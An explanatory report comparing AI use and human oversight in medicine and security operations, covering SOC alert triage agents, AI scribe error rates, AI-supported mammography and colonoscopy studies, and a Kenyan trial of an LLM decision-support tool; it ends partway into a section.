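# Should AI oversight depend on the field of use? Evidence from medicine and security operations

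## What clinicians and security analysts use AI for, and what oversight means

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the everyday work in medicine and computer security. Clinicians use it to write up visits, summarize research and, less often, suggest a diagnosis. Security analysts, who watch an organization's computer systems for signs of attack, use it to sort warnings and investigate the serious ones. Many of the newer tools in both fields are built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that answer questions and write in ordinary language. The two fields have very different rules for these tools. Lawmakers can set requirements by field, so that a medical tool has to meet conditions that a security tool does not (domain-based oversight), or they can set the same requirements for AI systems in every field (uniform oversight). The choice depends on what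 the tools do in each job and whether people can catch their mistakes in time.

### A consultation and a security alert

A primary-care consultation starts with the history. The patient describes the complaint, and the clinician asks about symptoms and earlier illnesses. *Acceptance of Medical History-Taking Supported by Artificial Intelligence and Chatbots*, a German survey, explains that the history and the physical examination together form the basis for the diagnosis. Most headaches, for example, are harmless, but a few come from bleeding in the brain. When a patient reports a severe headache, the clinician has to choose questions and tests that distinguish the two, judge how urgent the case is, and then treat the patient, refer them or send them home. A written note records all this for whoever sees the patient next. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of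 Medical AI*, clinicians also pick up diagnostic cues from follow-up questions and from how a patient moves and behaves, which a transcript of the conversation captures poorly or not at all.

The security task belongs to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Detection software raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, and an analyst then triages it. In both fields, triage means sorting cases by urgency or likely seriousness before examining them fully. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the usual division of labor: tier 1 does the first triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for hidden threats and does forensic work. A tier 1 analyst either closes the alert or escalates it.

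*HESP* (2026), a paper on triage software, gives an example that a physician would recognize. An alert reports a spike in failed logins and errors on a company's web servers. This looks like an attempt to get in with stolen passwords, but the cause could also be someone probing the database for weaknesses, a security scan the company authorized, a routine health check the software misread, or an administration page left open to the internet. Looking up the source address in a database of known attackers is slow, and a "malicious" result would fit three of the five explanations. Checking the administration page's settings is quick and conclusively confirms or rules out one of them. As with the headache, the analyst has to choose the next test and know when to stop.

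The two jobs differ in the volume of cases. At the SOC described in *SherAgent* (2026), thousands of raw alerts arrive each day, and hundreds still need human review after filtering. Analysts there spent 10 to 20 minutes on each serious alert, so 200 such alerts a day would take 33 to 67 hours of work. Teams cope by leaving some alerts uninvestigated. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that in many organizations this happens to nearly half of all alerts.

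### Where AI enters

AI can take over a piece of either task at five points.

| Step | Consultation | Security alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Preparing questions before the visit | Searching logs for related activity |
| Writing the record | Turning the conversation into a draft note | Summarizing the day's alerts |
| Sorting | Picking out patients who need urgent care | Ranking alerts, or closing and escalating them |
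| Recommending | Suggesting a diagnosis or a drug | Suggesting what to investigate next |
| Acting | Sending reminders or answering follow-up questions | Blocking a web address on the firewall |

The further down the table a use appears, the less chance there is to catch a mistake before it takes effect. A clinician can correct a draft note before signing it, whereas a firewall block takes effect immediately. Sorting deserves more scrutiny than its name suggests because it determines whether a person looks at the case at all.

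Most physicians who use AI still use it for the tasks near the top of the table. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians use at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offers. In the same survey, 39% use AI for summaries of research and standards of care and 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, but only 17% for help with diagnosis. Help with diagnosis is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a study of clinics in Kenya, found that clinicians used their AI tool mainly for difficult or unclear cases, and then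 decided whether to follow its advice.

AI use is less orderly in security. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that 79% of 444 security staff use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The rest use them without agreed ways of checking the results. *REFINE* (2026) cites earlier research in which analysts used LLMs mostly to understand evidence and seldom to make the triage decision. That may be changing, since vendors now sell AI agents, which can carry out several steps with software tools as well as answer questions. Hubbard (2026), in *The Augmented Analyst*, expects analysts to spend more time reviewing these agents' work.

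### Counting the mistakes

A false negative is a real disease or attack that a person or tool misses, and a false positive is a harmless case that they flag. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases are real, whether the cases are patients with headaches or alerts in a SOC. The base rate, the share of all cases that are real, is then 1%. A tool flags 9 of the 10 real cases and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of real cases that it flags, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 9 out of 108, or about 8%. The overall share of right answers is a poor guide here, because this tool gets 90% of cases right, while a tool that never flagged anything would get 99% right and miss all 10 real cases.

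Suppose the same tool is used in a specialist clinic, or on a network already under attack, where 100 cases in 1,000 are real. If its error rates stay the same, it flags 90 real cases and 90 harmless ones, and precision rises from 8% to 50%. Whether a tool is usable therefore depends partly on the setting, and good test results from one hospital or company may not carry over to the next.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how often a positive result is correct when the thing being detected is rare, using examples from medicine and security. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. For security, Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. For two-thirds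 of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag at most about one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson thought that with many more false alarms than that, the person on duty would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs of LLM agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. Each agent had to search the logs and then close or escalate the alert. The five designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. A sixth design, proposed in the paper, has one agent challenge the proposed decision and another judge the dispute, and it missed 3%. Its precision works out at about 95% in this sample, where 18% of the alerts came from an attack. If only one alert in a thousand did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%.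 The sample was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules, and no others, would have beaten all six designs.

### Human oversight

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system while it is in use, with the knowledge and power to correct, overrule or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight must be deliberate, with an organization assigning people to the job and training them for it. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Safety assurance is the evidence and safeguards that someone offers to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It doesn't guarantee oversight, since a tool can have excellent test results without anyone monitoring it in use.

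Having someone watch is not enough either. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power. The overseer can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it. A stop button that does not work gives no power, and neither does an objection that colleagues routinely ignore.
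- Epistemic access. The overseer knows enough to see that something is going wrong and what would help. A physician who sees a suggested drug but not the patient's allergies falls short.
- Self-control. The overseer can pay attention and follow through on a decision. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions. The overseer wants to reduce the risk. An analyst whose bonus depends on the number of alerts closed has a reason to want something else.

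On this account, power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An employer who gives an analyst only a few seconds per alert cannot fairly blame the analyst for missed threats. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which people are held responsible for harm they lack the means to prevent. People can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They also report the objection that organizations often buy AI hoping it will decide better than their experts, then appoint the same experts to catch its errors. This already happens in some areas of medical diagnosis.

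Overseers can step in at different moments. In the strictest arrangement, they approve each action. *Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System* describes a telemedicine service in rural Rajasthan where a health worker enters the patient's symptoms and vital signs, the software suggests a diagnosis and drugs, and a remote doctor can edit or reject every suggestion. The doctor must explicitly approve any medication before it goes out. This requires one human decision per action, and those decisions can get worse as cases pile up. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

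A person can instead supervise the system as it acts, and halt or override it when something looks wrong. This saves labor, but it works only if the person notices the problem in time, and people are bad at watching passively for long stretches. The remaining option is to audit afterwards. A senior radiologist might review a batch of past decisions, or a safety officer might look for a slow decline in accuracy. An audit comes too late to protect the affected patient or network, but it can reveal patterns that no single case shows and lead the organization to retrain or withdraw the tool. It has to include cases the system dismissed, because reviewing only the alerts that an AI agent escalated would never reveal an attack it missed.

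All these arrangements are open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of it from research on aviation and other monitoring work: people overlook problems that the automation fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. In an experiment, 2,784 participants who labeled data with AI help were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so researchers have had to test it separately in physicians and in people who sort phishing reports. Possible remedies include showing users early on how well a system performs and making them think a case through slowly.

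### Where the two fields may differ

The argument for separate rules rests on differences between medicine and security that are easier to assume than to show. One difference is who gets hurt, which in a consultation is the patient. In security, the harm falls first on the organization, but it can spread to people whose data the organization holds, and further if attackers reach the computers that run factories or buildings. Crowley singles out these computers as the place where a breach is most likely to do irreversible harm, and only 45% of the teams in the survey monitor them even in part.

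Medicine and security operations both have reversible and irreversible errors. An administrator can lift a mistaken block on a web address, and a doctor can correct a note, but nobody can recall stolen data or reverse the damage from an untreated bleed. This suggests that reversibility may depend more on the action than on the profession.

The time available for a decision also varies within each field. A suspected brain hemorrhage needs a quick decision, while a repeat prescription can usually wait for a signature. If a security tool has to cut off an intruder before anyone could read the alert, people can't approve each action first. They can only supervise the tool or audit its actions later.

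The two fields also differ in how soon anyone finds out about a mistake. A patient whose condition worsens may come back, which gives the clinician a chance to learn of the mistake, but Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review. Even so, the five common agent designs in their study ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, and four of them closed at least 88% of attack alerts when those searches returned no results.

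Finally, the fields differ in whether an opponent is trying to deceive the system. A disease does not adapt to the software used to detect it, so a tool's recall on last year's patients is a reasonable guide to its recall on next year's if the patients are similar. Attackers can study a detector and change their methods. They can also exploit the people who monitor it. Axelsson mentions old advice that the time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when the guards have grown used to false alarms.

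## AI that saves clinicians time: note-writing and breast screening

Hospitals buy many AI tools to save staff time, and researchers have tested two very different ones in randomized trials. AI scribes draft a clinician's notes, which the clinician can correct before signing. In Swedish breast screening, an AI risk score decided whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. An error in the score could mean that only one radiologist read a woman's mammogram and missed a tumor that a second would have found.

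### From recording to signature

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how this works at Stanford Health Care, where clinicians record the conversation with a phone app. Software transcribes the recording, and an LLM condenses the transcript into a note. The draft appears in the patient's electronic record within minutes, with sections for the history, the physical examination, test results, and the assessment and plan. The clinician then edits and signs it. The note includes a standard statement that the clinician told the patient about the tool and reviewed the text.

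Errors can enter at each step. The recording misses anything that nobody says aloud, such as what the clinician sees. Speech recognition can get words wrong, sometimes obviously. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a Dutch-speaking clinic, describes the stomach drug pantoprazole being transcribed as the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a remark that the patient "reports no fun". Other errors look plausible, such as the advice to continue chemotherapy that the same clinic once found in a cardiologist's draft after a patient had talked about a past cancer.

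### Minutes saved

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at UCLA Health that randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. Over two months, time per note fell 9.5% more among Nabla users than in the control group. For DAX users the difference was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

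The time saved per note is small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds for physicians using the Nabla scribe. The control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so the scribe accounts for about 23 seconds. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which probably reduced the average saving.

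Clinicians in a second trial used their scribe more and saved more time. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) covers 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, 48 of them physicians, who used a product called Abridge. They started in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The typical participant used the scribe for 71% of notes. Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour workday, after the researchers excluded a few extreme values.

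Two larger studies without random assignment also found time savings. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who had access to an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US health systems. TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* reports that the scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. The second study covered 902 clinicians and 1.6 million visits at the US hospital group Beth Israel Lahey Health. According to Infosalus' *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes*, these clinicians spent 1.2 minutes less on notes per visit, and frequent users spent 2.5 minutes less. Frequent users may differ from other clinicians in ways unrelated to the software, so the higher figure is a poor predictor of the time saved at a clinic that requires everyone to use it.

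AI note-writing does not seem to save physicians time in the evenings, when many catch up on their notes. Work outside clinic hours did not fall significantly in either of the larger studies. In Wisconsin, it fell by about 11 minutes a day after the researchers removed outliers, but the result was of borderline statistical significance.

Clinicians also tend to report bigger time savings than the software logs show. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in one medical group. The logs showed that frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, or a little over an hour less in a five-day week. Most participants, including those who seldom used the tool, said they saved hours a week.

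### Burnout

Both trials found some reduction in work exhaustion. At UCLA, it fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4 with DAX and by 0.23 with Nabla, compared with the control group, though the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35% over the trial. Consultant360 notes that professional fulfillment did not rise significantly there.

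DAX saved no measurable time, yet it had at least as much effect on exhaustion as Nabla, which did save time. Scribes may help in some way other than saving time. Ten Wisconsin clinicians said in interviews that they could concentrate on the patient and had less to keep in their heads. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, said in a statement quoted in HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) that savings this modest are unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout. The other possible explanation is that the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have just received a promising new tool may answer a burnout survey more positively. The trials can't separate the two explanations.

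*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a pooled review of the research on AI scribes and burnout, describes the evidence as limited. Most of it concerns two products, Abridge and DAX, and the predicted range of effects for a new clinic includes zero benefit.

### What scribes leave out or make up

The UCLA physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often missing information or wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild safety event. A pilot at the University of California, Davis provides actual counts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that could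 cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the physician had never proposed. Another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

These physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and they judged the notes mostly from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. They could have missed a plausible invented detail. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked notes against transcripts instead. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, using recordings and scripts with no real patients, and got 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of the 5,898 candidate errors that seemed important enough to check, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3%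 of the notes. The scribes had no patient record to draw on, though in a clinic they often would, and the figure falls to 24.8% if invented names, sexes and dates are not counted.

A physician on the team checked a sample of the suspected errors that the models had kept and confirmed 20 of 21. An outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12. Both also confirmed every suspected error in their samples that the models had rejected. Either the models rejected real errors and the true error rate is higher, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected error.

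The count also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues replaced the model's strict instruction with a lenient one, the model accepted 79.0% of a sample of candidates, up from 9.3%. Across the standards they tried, the share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Two vendors' error rates are therefore hard to compare unless somebody measured both the same way. Omissions, for example, made up 23.1% of the errors Fox and colleagues counted, against 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis, but the two teams' methods differed too much for either figure to confirm the other.

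Clinicians make mistakes in their notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a broader comparison, in which Veterans Health Administration researchers gave recordings of five standardized primary-care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases. However, those clinicians were working from a recording, and a physician with patients waiting may write a worse note. The reliability of the raters' scale is also doubtful, because in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, two ratings of the same emergency-department note barely correlated.

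### What the signature checks

The main safeguard against all these errors is the clinician who signs the note. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on scribes, finds that the documents agree most clearly on this point but differ on what the clinician should look for. In Great Britain, a scribe that only summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device.

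A signature shows that a clinician has accepted the note, but not how carefully they read it or what they compared it with. Clinicians normally have only their memory of the conversation to check against, and they may have seen several other patients since.

At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes entirely unedited. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because physicians had no concerns about two-thirds of the drafts in the rated sample. But one physician changed 1.9% of the scribe's words on average and another changed 69.3%, so a signature doesn't show how much work a physician put into a note.

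Nobody seems to have measured how many scribe errors clinicians catch. According to *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026), studies of scribes in use have concentrated on time and workload. The nearest figure comes from *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, which reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is encouraging, but a misheard word is often visible on the page. *For the record* warns that omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to think of what is missing.

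Fox and colleagues recommend that clinicians read five parts of a note closely before signing. Their audit found errors in each.

| Part of the note | What the scribe wrote |
|---|---|
| Allergies and drugs | Half the paracetamol dose that the clinician had specified |
| Physical examination | A description of a rash, after a telephone call in which the clinician could not examine the patient |
| Identity | A 32-year-old woman, for a patient who had given his name as John Smith |
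| Diagnosis | Advice for gastroenteritis, with no mention of gastroenteritis |
| Plans | A heart tracing (ECG) performed that day, when it still had to be arranged |

Most of these errors would look like ordinary entries to someone who had not heard the consultation. A clinician skimming for anything strange would notice a mention of plant care but miss a halved dose.

Careful checking also uses up the time that the scribe saves. In the simulations that *For the record* reviews, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, about as long as the UCLA physicians spent on a whole note before the trial. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but a clinic that measures only minutes saved can't tell whether clinicians are writing notes faster or checking them less carefully.

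A second AI could check the draft, but so far this works better for some errors than others. In a companion study by the same team, LLM reviewers were good at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing. This weakens one reassuring result from Wisconsin, where notes scored 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness, because that score apparently came from an LLM reviewer.

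Hospitals also have to keep checking a scribe after they buy it because, as Afshar and Baumann note, the vendor can update the software without telling anyone. Every two weeks, their team tested usage and documentation figures for sudden shifts and, according to Consultant360, found none.

### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. This catches more cancers than a single reading but takes twice the work. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could be used to select which images need a second reader.

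The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to standard double reading and half to reading with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that commercial software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to The ASCO Post.

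Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, and they found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms. Reducing the number of readers per mammogram could cut the reading by at most 50%, if every mammogram had one reader instead of two.

Finding more cancers is not enough to show the method is safe. Some of the extra tumors may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, while the single reader may be missing dangerous ones. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a woman has been told her mammogram looked normal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) counted those diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years for women with no further screening scheduled.

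HealthDay (2026) gives the final rates as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading, or roughly 82 cases against 93 in groups of about 53,000 women. AusDoc's headline reported a 12% cut, but a difference of 11 cases between counts of this size could easily arise by chance. The trial found the AI method non-inferior, meaning the data ruled out its being worse than double reading by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance as acceptable. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumors among the interval cancers in the AI group, which is promising but rests on even fewer cases.

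The other measures support the result. Recall, called sensitivity in screening research, was higher with AI than with double reading (73.8%). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, epocrates reports.

### Why a trial could justify less reading

The software's developers had already trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammography scans. A good score on stored images shows that software can rank them by risk, but not that a second radiologist is unnecessary, because that depends on which cancers the first one misses.

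Suppose each radiologist working alone misses 25 cancers in 100. If their misses are unrelated, a second reader will catch about 19 of the 25 that the first missed, leaving about 6 undetected. The second reader adds nothing if both always miss the same cancers. The software's usefulness also depends on whether it misses the same cancers as radiologists. A tumor that gets a low risk score and is also hard for a radiologist to see would go undetected, and testing the software alone can't show how often this happens.

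Radiologists may also read differently when they can see the software's marks. They may look harder at the marked areas and relax elsewhere, which is a form of automation bias. MASAI measured the combined result of software, radiologist and reading rule in an ordinary screening program, where cancer is rare. Women were randomly assigned to groups, so the double-reading group shows what would probably have happened without the AI. The researchers then waited for the missed cancers to appear. A test on stored images can include such cancers if someone has followed the women up, but it cannot show how the radiologists would have behaved.

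According to AJMC, Gommers concluded that the results potentially justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists. The evidence covers one reading rule in one country. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that when MASAI's final results came out, it was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported any. The trial offers little to a program that already uses a single radiologist, because there is no second reading to give up. It also does not support removing the last human reader, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Some security tools, by contrast, close cases that no person has looked at.

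### Colonoscopy without the AI

MASAI measured how well radiologists read with AI assistance. A study from Poland examined how clinicians who are used to AI perform without it. In a colonoscopy, a physician called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure. Endoscopists judge their work partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

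*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. It covered 795 examinations from before and 648 from after. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a plausible range for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the patients in the two periods were alike, endoscopists missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 in the second period.

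According to The Hospitalist, the drop appeared at all four centers, though its size varied greatly, and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. A journal comment quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025) called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine.

That reading needs caution because this was an observational study comparing two periods, and anything else that changed between them could have contributed. In a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. With more patients, endoscopists may have been rushed or tired. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas to find because of differences other than age and sex. The number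 of cancers found rose from 6 to 8, but those numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists may have changed their habits rather than lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability that took years to build. People used to software that points out growths might search less actively when it is off, but still find just as many when they concentrate. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of an effect on "endoscopist behaviour". A change of habit might reverse within weeks, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the same endoscopists for longer, with a stable workload, and test them after warning them that the AI was off.

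The reason makes no difference to the patient being examined. If a hospital's AI fails, its endoscopists need to work well without it, and the hospital won't know whether they can if it measures only AI-assisted examinations. It could do some examinations without AI and track the detection rate in those, although those patients might miss the benefit of the software.

Trainees, by contrast, may never learn the skill. Raka and colleagues worry that AI scribes could have this effect, because writing a note from scratch forces a student to decide what matters and why. They propose that students learn to write notes before editing an AI's drafts and keep practicing without AI afterwards. They would also plant errors in simulated notes and count how many the students find. Experienced clinicians could take the same test, which would supply the missing figure for how many errors clinicians catch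 before signing a note. Some security analysts have similar worries about beginners who no longer investigate alerts themselves.

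## A trial of AI decision support in Kenyan primary care

AI decision support gives clinicians feedback on a decision while there is still time to change it, whereas an AI scribe records what they have decided. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a decision support tool called AI Consult and has tested it on thousands of patients. Most of these patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised internship and diagnoses and prescribes without a physician. A clinical officer quoted in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) says that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

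### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool runs inside the electronic medical record during a visit. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the complaint, diagnosis or drugs, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an LLM made by OpenAI. It also sends instructions that summarize Kenyan guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

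Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell icon, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or keep it.

Michigan Public describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and included advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

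Much of the design work went into deciding when to run the check and what should trigger an alert. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the standard for histories to keep clinicians from ignoring alerts altogether.

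### What happened to the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial was cluster-randomized, with each clinician's patients forming a cluster. If the researchers had randomized patients instead, clinicians could have applied what they learned from the AI to patients in the comparison group. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

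The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit to find out whether treatment had failed. Failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each reported event.

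Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The main analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, and gave an odds ratio of 0.77. Odds are failures divided by non-failures, so a ratio below 1 favors the AI group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from 45% lower odds of failure with AI to 8% higher odds. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure.

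### Why the adjusted result points the other way

Without adjustment, the odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly favoring the group without AI. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss this reversal, but a likely reason is that the two groups' patients came from different clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
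| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,200 (2.6%) | 24 of 1,200 (2%) |

In the hypothetical example, patients seen with AI do better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of them attended the clinic where failures are more common. The real trial had similar imbalances. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw totals make the AI group look worse than it should. A few clinical officers with unusually many failures could also distort the totals.

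The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model, and a benefit that appears only after adjustment calls for caution. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure matches the adjusted odds ratio but does not show that slightly more patients in the AI group had a failure. The model's estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Its estimates also favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average.

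### Why the trial would have to be much larger

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A smaller benefit requires far more patients. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. A fall from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300 patients per group, and a fall from 2% to 1.5% about 10,800. Because the formula squares the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients. Randomizing clinicians adds to this, since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for 50% more patients on that account, which would bring a trial of the smaller effect to about 32,000 people before any dropouts.

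Halving the failure rate was a lot to hope for, because some patients get worse despite correct treatment, and others can't afford the drugs or don't take them. Suppose a quarter of failures come from mistakes the tool could catch. Even if it caught all of them and clinicians always acted on its advice, the failure rate would fall only from 2% to 1.5%.

Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial report gives a figure of more than 100,000 for rare events such as hospitalization and death. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of cost and logistics.

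The Swedish screening trial also needed more than 100,000 women, even though it studied one disease and its outcome was closely tied to reading the mammogram. AI Consult comments on coughs, rashes, high blood pressure and everything else that brings people to a clinic. No single-disease measure can capture its value, so researchers have to use a general outcome that most patients never experience, whatever the clinician does.

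### Notes, time and cost

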